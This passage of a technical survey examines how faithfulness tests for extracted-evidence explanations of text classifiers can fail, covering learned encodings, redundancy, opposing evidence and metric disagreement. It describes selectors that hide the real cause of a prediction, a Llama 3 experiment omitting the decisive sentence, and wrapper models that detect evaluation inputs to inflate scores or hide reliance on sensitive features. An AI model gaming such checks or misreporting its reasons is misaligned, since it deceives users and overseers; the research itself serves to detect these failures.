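| The first report, valid or not | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |

With two equally likely answers, a selector that doesn't encode never needs to score below −0.69, the logarithm of one half, so a STRIPE-X score below that is a sign of encoding. EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation first, but it ranks the selector that hides c above the one that always shows the first report. If an interface allows only one chip, tuning a selector for the best EVAL-X score would produce one that hides c.

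An experiment with pictures of cats and dogs had almost the same structure. Each image combined two animal pictures with a colored area that showed which animal determined the label. ROAR gave 0.69 both to the complete explanation and to one that showed the right animal but hid the color. EVAL-X scored the complete explanation at −0.34 and the one without the color at −0.41, still better than the −0.61 for always showing the same corner. STRIPE-X scored the explanation without the color at −0.87 and left the same-corner explanation at −0.61.

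Puli and colleagues also found this kind of encoding when a language model selected its own evidence. They gave Llama 3 (2024) invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the review or read "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to judge the reviewer's opinion of the film and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

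Llama 3 had no predictor to share a code with, so something else must have caused the omission. People would probably also give "hollow" as the reason and forget to mention the second sentence.

STRIPE-X relies on trained models to estimate the probabilities, and poor estimates can result in a bad score for a selector that doesn't encode, or in a failure to detect encoding. It also has to be calculated over many texts, because encoding is a property of how the selector chooses, so a user with one ticket and one set of chips can't calculate it.

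### Making the decision before choosing the evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order in a procedure they call predict-select-verify. The predictor decides on the full text first, and any selection must then pass the evidence-only test. BLIP works this way, and chips for Jev have to, because customers can't retrain the model. Because the selection comes afterwards, the selector can't influence the decision. If the developer also freezes the predictor's weights, the predictor can't learn a code from the selector. On the support ticket, a selector that used s1 to mean "urgent" would fail the test with the toy classifier, which gives s1 alone a probability of 0.269.

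Jacovi and Goldberg say that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are then impossible. This is true of codes that the two parts learn together, but some of the same misleading selections can still pass. In the film review, a frozen classifier might answer "negative" because of "Iran" but give the same answer when shown only "disappointed". Selecting "disappointed" would then pass the test and still hide the reason for the original answer. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the selected text supports the decision and is sufficient for it, not that it includes everything the predictor considered.

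The two-report example also passes. Its classifier was never trained with the selector, yet r1 keeps the label without c. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent encoding by training its predictor only on random selections, then tuning the selector against it. On artificial data with a control flow feature, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. But when Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one of the four areas in the cat-and-dog images, it still showed the right animal and left out the color every time. The length limit seems to matter here, so an interface that shows only one or two chips may encourage such omissions.

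A selector can also exploit the predictor's default answer, which the predictor still gives when it sees only irrelevant chips. Hiding everything relevant effectively signals that answer, although nobody trained the predictor to respond to the signal.

The risk grows when a developer tunes the selector against the frozen predictor. The predictor can't adapt to the selector, but the selector can learn which words produce a given answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with EVAL-X. One method queried evaluation models to find words that made them predict a chosen label, and used those words as the explanation. EVAL-X failed to flag these selections once they reached 50 words or word fragments. Another method chose words that occurred much more often with one label than with others, and EVAL-X failed to flag its selections at every length from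 10 to 100.

Giving the selector a category to support can be enough to leak the answer. *Don't be fooled* (2023) found that when some explanation methods were given a category to explain, the inputs they selected seemed to predict the answer better than the full input did, which suggests that the selections gave away the label. Methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all categories didn't show this problem. A chip selector could therefore be designed to keep a probability of 0.6 near 0.6 instead of pushing it as high as possible.

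*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses one model to highlight words and classify texts. The model learns to classify from complete texts only. It also scores each word, and training adjusts the scores so that the highlighted words lead the model to the right category and the remaining words don't. Brinner and Zarrieß say this avoids the dominant selector entirely, because the model never learns to classify from highlighted text. This rules out a learned code, but training still favors highlights that happen to lead the model to the right category.

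Their use of the remaining words is an improvement in the two-report example. Hiding r1 leaves the probability of "failed" at 0.5, while hiding both c and r1 lowers it to 0.25. Training a selector to lower that probability far enough would therefore favor highlights that include c, unless the penalty for longer highlights was too strong.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a further check that could reveal c without any training. The user names the answer they expected and a part of the text that supports it. The system then looks for the smallest addition to that part that restores the classifier's original answer. In one of their examples, a classifier labeled a news item about a fault in Siemens phones "science and technology" instead of "business". Removing the headline corrected the label, and adding back just the word "Siemens" made it wrong again.

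In the two-report example, a customer might ask why the answer was not "arrived" and point to r2. Given r2 alone, the classifier assigns "failed" a probability of 0.25. Adding either c or r1 raises it to 0.5, a tie. The classifier returns to "failed" only when c and r1 are both added, so the explanation has to show c.

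## Redundant sentences, lost context and opposing evidence

Chips can pass the evidence-only test without help from a code, a default answer or unfamiliar input, and still leave out much of what the prediction depended on. An omitted sentence may repeat the evidence in the chips, count against the answer, or change what the chips mean. Some predictions don't come from particular sentences.

### Enough for the answer, but not necessary

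Evidence is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when shown only that evidence, and necessary if removing it changes the answer. On the support ticket, s2 (the failed payout) and s3 (the Friday deadline) are together sufficient but not necessary. The answer stays "urgent" without them unless s4, which also reports the failed payout, is removed too. The classifier therefore depends on the payout failure, but not on which of the two sentences reports it.

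Carton and colleagues treat comprehensiveness as a measure of necessity, and under their definitions a faithful explanation should score well on both that and sufficiency. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) states the second requirement in terms of uncertainty:

H(Y | remaining text) ≥ H(Y | selected text) + h

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the label Y is, and h is a chosen margin. The text left out should be clearly less informative about the label than the text selected. In the same paper, selections should also be short and mostly in one piece. These aims conflict when a document repeats itself, because meeting the inequality may require selecting every repetition.

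Redundancy is one form of interaction, which means that the effect of one sentence depends on whether another is present. For two sentences a and b, with the rest of the text fixed, it can be calculated as:

interaction = z(both) − z(a only) − z(b only) + z(neither)

For s2 and s4, with s3 kept, this gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2. The negative result means the two sentences overlap. For s2 and s3, with s4 removed, it gives 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so their effects simply add up. Neither a list with one score per sentence nor a row of chips can show these values.

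### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured repetition in long documents that contain charts and tables. They looked for "copies", other places in the document that state a required fact on their own. For 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, the language model Claude found a copy outside the passages that the dataset's creators had marked. Two people who rechecked some of Claude's work found copies it had missed, which suggests a true rate of 30–33%, although this correction rests on only 15 questions.

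The rate varies greatly with the type of document. In their two samples, 14 of 26 questions (54%) about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides. Liu and Ding (2026) report a similar contrast in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*. In a dataset of medical trial articles, 27.48% of examples had more than one acceptable passage of evidence, compared with only 2.13% of the Wikipedia documents in another dataset.

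Yuan and colleagues then tested how repetition affects deletion. They gave four models six pages that included a fact and at least one copy of it, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They covered the marked passage, then every copy they knew of as well.

| Model | Still correct without the marked passage | Still correct without any known copy | Correct after the first removal, wrong after the second |
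|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For roughly half of these questions, then, a tester who removed only the marked passage would have found that the model didn't need it, although the answer depended on the fact the passage stated. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. The samples are small (25 to 32 questions per model), and Yuan and colleagues chose the questions because copies existed, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general.

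A tester might want to know whether the model needs a particular passage, whether its answer depends on the fact stated there, and which copy of the fact it used. Removing the passage shows whether the model needs it, and removing every copy of the fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact. No combination of removals can show which copy the model used. In the toy classifier, that question has no answer, because the rule is "s2 or s4". Labeling a chip for s2 "the model used this sentence" would therefore go beyond what any deletion test can support. A label like "payout failure, mentioned twice" would be more accurate.

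Repetition also affects which chips appear. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text-only model, the highest-ranked marked passage had an average rank of 2.7 when its fact appeared only once and 13 when there were copies, with a score about a third as high. Together, the copies received about as much credit as a single passage would have, so an interface with three chips could easily omit the fact that mattered most.

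One remedy is to find the copies and treat them as a group. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might state it, and check each one. Removing the whole group closed 78% of the gap between the effect of removing one passage and the effect of removing every known copy. Removing every block of text with the same key words or numbers worked at least as well on the answers but removed three times as much of the page. A number like "41%" can occur many times with unrelated meanings.

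An answer may stay the same after its chips are removed because the input still contains copies of their evidence, so an unchanged answer is a poor reason to reject the chips until those copies have been found. Yuan and colleagues considered a system that withholds an answer whenever it stays the same without its evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this system would have withheld 86.2% of the correct answers whose facts had copies, but only 15.7% of those whose facts appeared once.

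### Four categories of questions in the Jevidence tests

Redundancy also helps explain why Jevidence found human-marked evidence more often than leave-one-out did, although it had learned from leave-one-out scores. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by sorting their 3,279 test questions according to how the marked passages affected the model. For each question, they ran the model without any of the marked units and again with only those units. The second run is an evidence-only test of the human marks. They then put each question into the first category that fitted:

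1. One marked unit matters by itself: deleting it lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
2. The marked units matter only together: there are at least two, no single deletion has that effect, but deleting all of them does.
3. Unmarked text also contains the evidence: deleting all the marked units changes the probability by less than 0.05, the marked units alone keep the answer with at least half its original probability, and removing the whole document changes the answer.
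4. The decision does not need the document: this category takes all the remaining questions.

The support ticket can illustrate the first three categories, depending on which sentences people mark. If they mark s2 and s3, the ticket belongs in the first category, because deleting s3 lowers the probability by 0.222. If they mark s2 and s4, it belongs in the second, because deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.222. If they mark only s2, it belongs in the third, because deleting s2 changes nothing, s2 alone still gives "urgent" at 0.731, and a blank ticket gives "not urgent".

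The evidence-only rule in the third category is lenient. With three or more options, an answer's probability could fall from 0.90 to 0.46 and the answer would still count as preserved.

The table shows Jevidence's lead over leave-one-out in Hit@1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked unit was a marked one.

| Model | One marked unit matters | Each of the other three categories | All questions |
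|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 1.2 points | 20–30 points | 11.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 4.6 points | 34–42 points | 26.0 points |

The overall lead is an average across the categories, so these figures also give a rough idea of the categories' sizes. They imply that a single marked unit mattered for about 43–63% of questions on Jeff-1.1-Large and 27–43% on Gemma-4-31B-it. For the remaining 37–57% and 57–73%, which fall into the other three categories, deleting any one marked unit barely lowered the model's confidence.

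Jeff-1.1-Large is the same Gemma model after further training as a decision model. That training may have made its answers depend more on individual passages. It may also have made its probabilities less extreme, making the effect of a deletion easier to see.

Cheng and colleagues count all three of the other categories as weaknesses of leave-one-out. This makes sense for finding relevant passages. For judging faithfulness, only two of them are weaknesses, because leave-one-out misses evidence the model may well have used when that evidence matters only jointly or also appears elsewhere. The third category, where the model needs no document, is not a weakness for this purpose.

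A model can answer without the document by relying on the question, the list of options, or facts it learned in training. For example, it might answer that a medical abstract "contradicts" the claim that smoking prevents lung cancer even without seeing the abstract. In such cases, low leave-one-out scores are correct, as they may have been for the placeholder "x" in FinQA-CF, and almost any sentence would pass the evidence-only test. The faithful explanation would be a notice that the answer doesn't depend on the document.

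The name of this last category doesn't describe every question in it, because the category also includes questions that fit nowhere else. If people marked only s1 ("I have been a customer for six years") on the support ticket, deleting it would change nothing, and s1 alone would give "not urgent". The ticket would then count as one that doesn't need the document, even though the toy classifier uses the document. A question would also go there if deleting the marked passages raised the model's confidence by 0.05 or more, which would mean that those passages count against the model's answer. The first two rules cover only falls in probability, and the third requires almost no change.

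### Evidence against the answer

Suppose the customer adds a sixth sentence to the ticket, s6: "The bank says the payout will arrive tonight." It lowers z for the full ticket from 3 to 1.5, so the ticket is still classified as urgent, but with a probability of 0.818 instead of 0.953.

| Text shown | P(urgent) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full ticket, with s6 | 0.818 | 0 |
| s2 and s3 | 0.953 | −0.135 |
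| s2, s3 and s6 | 0.818 | 0 |
| s3 and s6 | 0.378 | 0.440 |

The chips s2 and s3 pass the test but omit the reason for doubt. They even get a better (lower) sufficiency score than the set that includes the bank's message and reproduces the original probability exactly. Normalised sufficiency doesn't fix this, because it counts any rise in confidence as no loss and gives both sets a perfect score. A search for a minimal set would also drop s6, because the label stays the same without it.

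Using the absolute difference between the two probabilities would correct this. The chips without s6 would then score 0.135, and the set with s6 would get the better score of 0. A clearly negative sufficiency score is still worth investigating because it may mean that the missing text opposes the answer, though it doesn't always. Kamp and colleagues found that ModernBERT's scores were negative overall while BERT's were positive on the same tasks, and they suggest that the models may react differently to the loss of connecting words.

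Opposing evidence also means that adding text can reverse a classifier's answer. Liu and Ding's method relies on the fact that if a passage contains complete evidence, every longer passage around it does too. This is true by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give the same answer for the longer passage. On the new ticket, the classifier answers "urgent" from s2 alone but "not urgent" from s2 and s6 together (z = −0.5), although the report of the failed payout is still there.

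Under RUBEN's stricter rule, an explanation must still produce the same label when any other text is added, so s2 alone would not qualify. Together, s2 and s3 would qualify because they keep the label even when s6 is added. That makes the chips more trustworthy, but the user still doesn't see the opposing evidence in s6.

The information needed to show opposing evidence is often already available. Deleting s6 raises the probability, so its leave-one-out score is −0.135. An interface that displays only the highest positive scores leaves s6 out, but it could show it as a chip of a different color, labeled "counts against".

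In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) call text that opposes a prediction "counter-evidence", and their experiments show when it is useful. In one task, people saw only the top evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the category. The explanation method earned points when the guess matched the model's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. This task rewards one-sided explanations, much as the evidence-only test does.

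Another of their tasks used low-confidence predictions. People saw the predicted category, the probabilities, and the top evidence on both sides, then guessed the true category without reading the text. This is closer to what a support manager does when deciding whether a borderline ticket can wait until morning.

In fact-checking, Bussotti and colleagues color supporting evidence green, refuting evidence red and irrelevant text gray. In one example, a retrieved sentence is red because it attributes an aircraft's production rights to someone other than the company named in the claim. But their experiments on real-world claims left out those labeled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, because none of the models they tested could return that label. This removed 233 claims, or 6.53% of the dataset's training and development examples.

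If a classifier has no label for mixed evidence, it has to choose a side, and chips that show only that side make the matter look settled. The language models in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed opposing items and then gave a one-sided verdict. Users can catch that mistake only if the interface shows the opposing items.

### When a sentence is the wrong unit

Even when chips show evidence for both sides, each chip shows a sentence without its context, and some sentences mean little alone. For example, a ticket might read "The bank rejected my transfer. It was for this month's rent." If a chip shows only the second sentence, neither the user nor the classifier can tell what "it" was. The chip may therefore fail the evidence-only test, even though the sentence made the full ticket more urgent.

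*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) tested models on commonsense questions for which people had written short explanations, meant to be read together with the question. Giving models the question as well as the explanation raised accuracy by 5–12% compared with giving them the explanation alone. The evidence-only test keeps the question, so it avoids this particular problem, but a chip that refers back to a deleted sentence similarly loses its context.

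Tables have a similar weakness when a row and its heading are separate units. A user who sees only the row "Net income 629,551" can't tell which year it describes. An interface could attach the heading to the row, or the preceding sentence to a chip that begins with a pronoun. The tester would then have to include the added text in the second run, so that the model gets the same text as the user.

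A sentence can also reverse the meaning of another. For example, a review might read "Everyone told me this film was a masterpiece. They were wrong." Shown alone, the first sentence suggests a positive review. The second sounds negative, which might be enough for a classifier to return "negative", so it could pass the evidence-only test as the only chip. But a user who saw only that chip wouldn't know what people were wrong about. In Puli and colleagues' invented reviews, Llama 3 usually left out the sentence containing the reversal instead.

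Some conclusions depend on several sentences together. Suppose a ticket reads "Payouts require a balance of €50. My balance is €40," and a classifier predicts whether the system will block the payout. Let z, the log-odds of "blocked", be 3 if both sentences are present and −3 otherwise. The probability of "blocked" is then 0.953 with both sentences and 0.047 with either one alone. The interaction is z with both sentences, minus z with each one alone, plus z with neither, which is 3 − (−3) − (−3) + (−3) = 6. It is positive because neither sentence raises z without the other.

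The evidence-only test handles this case well if it receives both sentences, since either chip alone fails and the two together pass. The difficulty is in choosing the chips. A method that starts with nothing and adds one sentence at a time gets no improvement from either sentence at first, so it may choose an irrelevant sentence instead. Leave-one-out finds both, but gives each a score of 0.905, as if each were responsible for nearly the whole answer. An interface limited to one chip can't give a sufficient explanation.

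Long sentences cause the opposite problem, because a chip can contain much more than the part that mattered. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a medical abstract supports the claim that stroke patients who had taken newer blood thinners were more likely to die in hospital than those who had taken warfarin, an older one. One long sentence reports that the risk was higher with the newer drugs than with no blood thinner. Another reports that it was 5.7 percentage points lower with the newer drugs than with warfarin. A hurried reader could take the first sentence as support for the claim, because the words that rule this out are at the beginning of a sentence full of statistics.

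Shorter extracts might help. Perplexity's Locate can return a single word or number, but its near tie with Jevidence doesn't show whether that makes explanations better, because Cheng and colleagues compared the two by matching each of Locate's extracts to the sentence or other unit it overlapped most. Locate could therefore get credit for a whole sentence after picking out a small part of it.

Cutting too much can also remove words that the model uses. Kamp and colleagues used a hate-speech dataset in which several people had highlighted the important words in each post. On all four models, keeping every word that anyone had highlighted gave better sufficiency scores than keeping only the words that everyone had highlighted. Longer selections are likely to score better anyway, so this doesn't prove that the disputed words were especially important, but it suggests that the words everyone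 highlighted were not always enough.

Finally, some predictions depend on the document as a whole. For example, a classifier that detects angry complaints might receive a 20-sentence letter in which every sentence is slightly irritable. If z is −3 plus 0.3 for each such sentence, the full letter has z = 3 and a probability of 0.953. Deleting any one sentence lowers the probability by only about 0.016. The best two chips alone give a probability of 0.083, so they fail the test. At least 11 of the 20 sentences are needed to keep the label.

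Any 11 of the letter's sentences would be enough, so there are 167,960 equally good explanations of that size, all too long for a row of chips. It would be more accurate to tell the user that the letter's general tone produced the result. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with questions such as how many line plots a report contains, and excluded them from their study because the answer has no particular location in the document.

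If a classifier marks every ticket with at least five sentences as urgent, deleting any sentence from the original five-sentence ticket changes the answer. "Thank you for your help" then gets the same high leave-one-out score as the sentence about the failed payout, and every pair of chips fails the evidence-only test. The tester could identify length as the cause by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones of similar length, because the answer would stay the same whichever sentences they replaced.

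Sentence order can matter too. "I cancelled the order. I placed it again" describes an active order, but the same sentences in reverse describe a cancelled one. A tester can shuffle the full document's sentences several times and run the classifier on each version. If the answer changes, it depends partly on sentence order. Separate chips don't show this dependence, even when the interface lists them in their original sequence.

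## How well the test separates good explanations from bad ones

The evidence-only test is hard to check against known answers, because nobody knows which sentences a neural network's prediction really depended on. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) names this as a main challenge in comparing measures of faithfulness. Researchers have worked around this problem by using explanations that are almost certainly bad, by building models whose reasons they know, and by checking whether different measures agree.

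### Real explanations against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used random explanations as the bad ones. For each text, they took the word scores from a real method, such as LIME or leave-one-out, and made a rival explanation by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. A good measure should prefer the real explanation. They call the share of pairs in which it does so "diagnosticity":

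D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

F is the measure, and u and v are two explanations of the same prediction. Choosing between them at random would score 50%.

Chan and colleagues tested six measures on two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. They used BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), an older and simpler design, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model.

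| Measure | What it checks | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability when the top words are removed | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when only the top words are kept | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability follows the scores as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether the probability follows the scores as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
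| Share of words to flip | How many top words must go before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Flip from the top word | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best overall and needed at most five extra runs per text, so Chan and colleagues recommend both. However, sufficiency failed to rank the real explanation higher in about a quarter of the pairs. A developer comparing two methods over thousands of texts can tolerate this error rate if the errors aren't systematic, but it is high for someone checking the chips on a single ticket.

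The 8% in the last row is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss because most of the failures are ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually get the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a preference.

Nearly all random pairs of sentences from the support ticket also kept the label. A tester who records only "pass" or "fail" therefore loses most of the test's ability to tell explanations apart.

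Random scores are easy to beat, however. A harder test would be to reject a relevant, convincing sentence that the model never used, and this experiment doesn't show how often sufficiency would do that. LIME and leave-one-out also delete words to compute their scores, as the measures do, which may give them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

The experiment also assumes that the real explanations are better than the random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above 1 − ε for every pair, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They argue that ε should be small but don't measure it. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular explanation methods did no better than random on images. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with a transparent model, such as linear regression, whose weights would give a known correct explanation.

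### Models whose reasons are known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made the comparison harder in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by planting the reason in the model. One question has the form "Is Rihanna a singer?" They alter one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no". The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, although it sounds equally sensible for both and supports the same answer.

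Another task is to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". An ordinary model should answer two. A model altered to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture should also answer two, but because it counts "countertop" and "kiwifruit".

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four such tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. All seven often did no better than a random baseline. Measures that gave a continuous score did better than those that gave only a yes or no, which fits the results for label changes above.

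The seven measures judge explanations written in sentences, for example by inserting a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that word. None of them is the evidence-only test, so the results don't give an error rate for chips, but they do show that measures with a sensible rationale can fail when the rival explanations are convincing. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, so the comparison also depends on the models answering as if that fact were true.

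A developer could plant a cue for chips too, for example by adding "Sent from the mobile app" to some training tickets and labeling exactly those tickets urgent. If adding or removing that sentence then changes the classifier's answer on new tickets, and nothing else does, the developer knows the correct chip. The evidence-only test should pass a chip with that sentence and fail s2 and s3.

A single decisive sentence is the easiest case, so the developer should also plant a cue that appears twice in each ticket and a pair of sentences that matter only together. Chips are most likely to mislead in those two cases.

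### Better scores for the same explanations

If the explanations stay the same, a measure of their faithfulness shouldn't improve much. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper contains a second model, trained to recognize whether an input is a complete text, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. It also recognizes which label the explanation belongs to. It then does one of three things:

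- **Complete text:** It passes the text to the original classifier and returns the usual answer.
- **Explanation alone:** It gives the label a probability of 1.
- **Text without the explanation:** It gives the label a probability of 0.

Users would notice no difference, since they submit only complete texts. The table shows the scores on film reviews when the explanation is the top 10% of words. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

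| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout. On some other datasets it fell by at most 1.5 points because the wrapper sometimes misclassified a complete text as a shortened one.

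Random words scored better on both measures with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Sufficiency improved little for the real methods because the original classifier was already about 86% confident on the explanations alone. On yes-or-no questions, where there was more room for improvement, sufficiency improved by 0.20 on average.

The original scores are also a reason for caution, because whether a method appears to work at all can depend on the setup. Without any wrapper, random words had better sufficiency than attention or integrated gradients. DeYoung and colleagues, who averaged over several explanation lengths, had found attention far better than random words on the same reviews.

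An ordinary classifier has no such wrapper, which would have to be built deliberately. The risk is greater with closed models, where the vendor knows how customers test explanations and customers can't inspect the software. Testing with random sentences would expose a wrapper that reacted only to the length of the input, but not one that recognized the chips. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who used a similar wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

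Scores can lose their value without any deception. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score valid for existing systems may stop being valid once developers build new ones mainly to raise it. Chan and colleagues' figures came from methods that don't select words by their sufficiency, so the figures may not hold for a method like BLIP, which uses the test to choose its sentences.

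### Sufficiency as a guide to useful passages

Some researchers have also used sufficiency to judge whether a passage that people marked is good evidence. If sufficiency is a reliable guide, passages with good scores should be especially helpful for training a classifier.

Kamp and colleagues tested this on 14 versions of six datasets. They trained four models to pay more attention to the marked words, which improved average performance on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. Sufficiency didn't reliably predict where this training would help. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency scores tended to gain more, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model learned to find the marked words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency isn't a good guide to which information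 to emphasize in training.

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, used sufficiency as a filter. Their models predicted from pathology reports which of 69 sites a cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted passages that supported the correct site. The passages averaged about 14 words, in reports of about 600.

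They added these passages to the training data as separate short texts. Their version of sufficiency is 1 minus any fall in probability, so higher is better. They tried removing passages that scored 0.2 or less, and then those that scored 0.817 or less. They chose the second threshold to remove most of the passages that had led to wrong predictions. The table gives the F1 score averaged over all sites, weighting rare and common sites equally.

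| Added to 87,252 training reports | Number added | F1, basic model | F1, model with added phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All highlighted passages | 96,679 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Passages scoring above 0.2 | 94,176 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Passages scoring above 0.817 | 80,950 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| More complete reports | 96,679 | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The lenient filter helped the basic model. The strict filter did worse than the lenient one on both models, and worse than no filter on the model with phrase-level attention. This may be because a model can often learn from the passages it currently misclassifies. Adding complete reports worked better than adding passages in every case, and Metzner and colleagues recommend that specialists spend their time labeling more of these reports.

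These results show that the evidence-only test's score shouldn't be used as a general rating of evidence. For instance, a company that kept only chips scoring above 0.8 as training examples might discard the ones that would most improve its classifier. Neither study tested whether chips explain a prediction, so the results don't show that the test fails to measure faithfulness.

### When sound measures disagree

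Measures of faithfulness often disagree. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of a classifier's prediction for a film review that reads "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well." Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out's explanation first and LIME's last. The measure that counts how many words must be removed before the label changes ranked them the other way round.

It would be natural to conclude that one of the measures must be faulty, but sound measures can conflict too. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues covers a measure called infidelity as well as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every part of the text a score. It uses the scores to predict how far the model's output will fall when parts are removed, and compares this with what happens:

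infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Their proof uses four abstract features, which we can think of as sentences. The model's output is 20 on the full text. Deleting sentence 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table compares three explanations, with the two highest-scoring sentences as the chips.

| Scores for sentences 1 to 4 | Chips | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
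|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of each single deletion, yet its two chips alone keep only 1 of the 20 points. Adding a sentence never lowers the model's output, so the model isn't behaving erratically. Dividing the outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged.

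Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices behind every measure of this kind:

1. Which altered texts to compare with the original.
2. What result counts in the explanation's favor.
3. How to combine the results into one score.

The evidence-only test uses one altered text, the chips alone, so it has no results to combine. It counts a high probability for the original answer as favorable. Comprehensiveness uses the text without the chips and counts a low probability for that answer as favorable. Infidelity can use many altered texts, counts accurate predictions as favorable, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published measures by which altered texts they use, what they count as favorable, and how they combine results.

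This also means that a diagnosticity score can show how reliably a measure rates real explanations above random ones, but not whether the measure tests the right property.

### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation should be tested against what it claims. Two chips could mean that the prediction depended on those sentences or that those sentences are enough for the prediction, and each claim needs a different test. On this view, a requirement that explanations be "faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the claim.

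The main example comes from lending. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". Under official guidance, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the notice must include every principal reason. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular method for finding them.

In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in output among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares.

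Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

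With the other factors set to the reference, missed payments and inquiries keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair. The bank's notice would therefore score highest on sufficiency, which an evidence-only test measures. Resetting those two factors removes 5.5 points, but resetting missed payments and credit use removes 7, so a notice citing that pair would score higher on comprehensiveness.

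The notices are meant partly to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications, which is a reason to mention credit use. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither counts in the ranking, as with s2 and s4 on the support ticket. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open.

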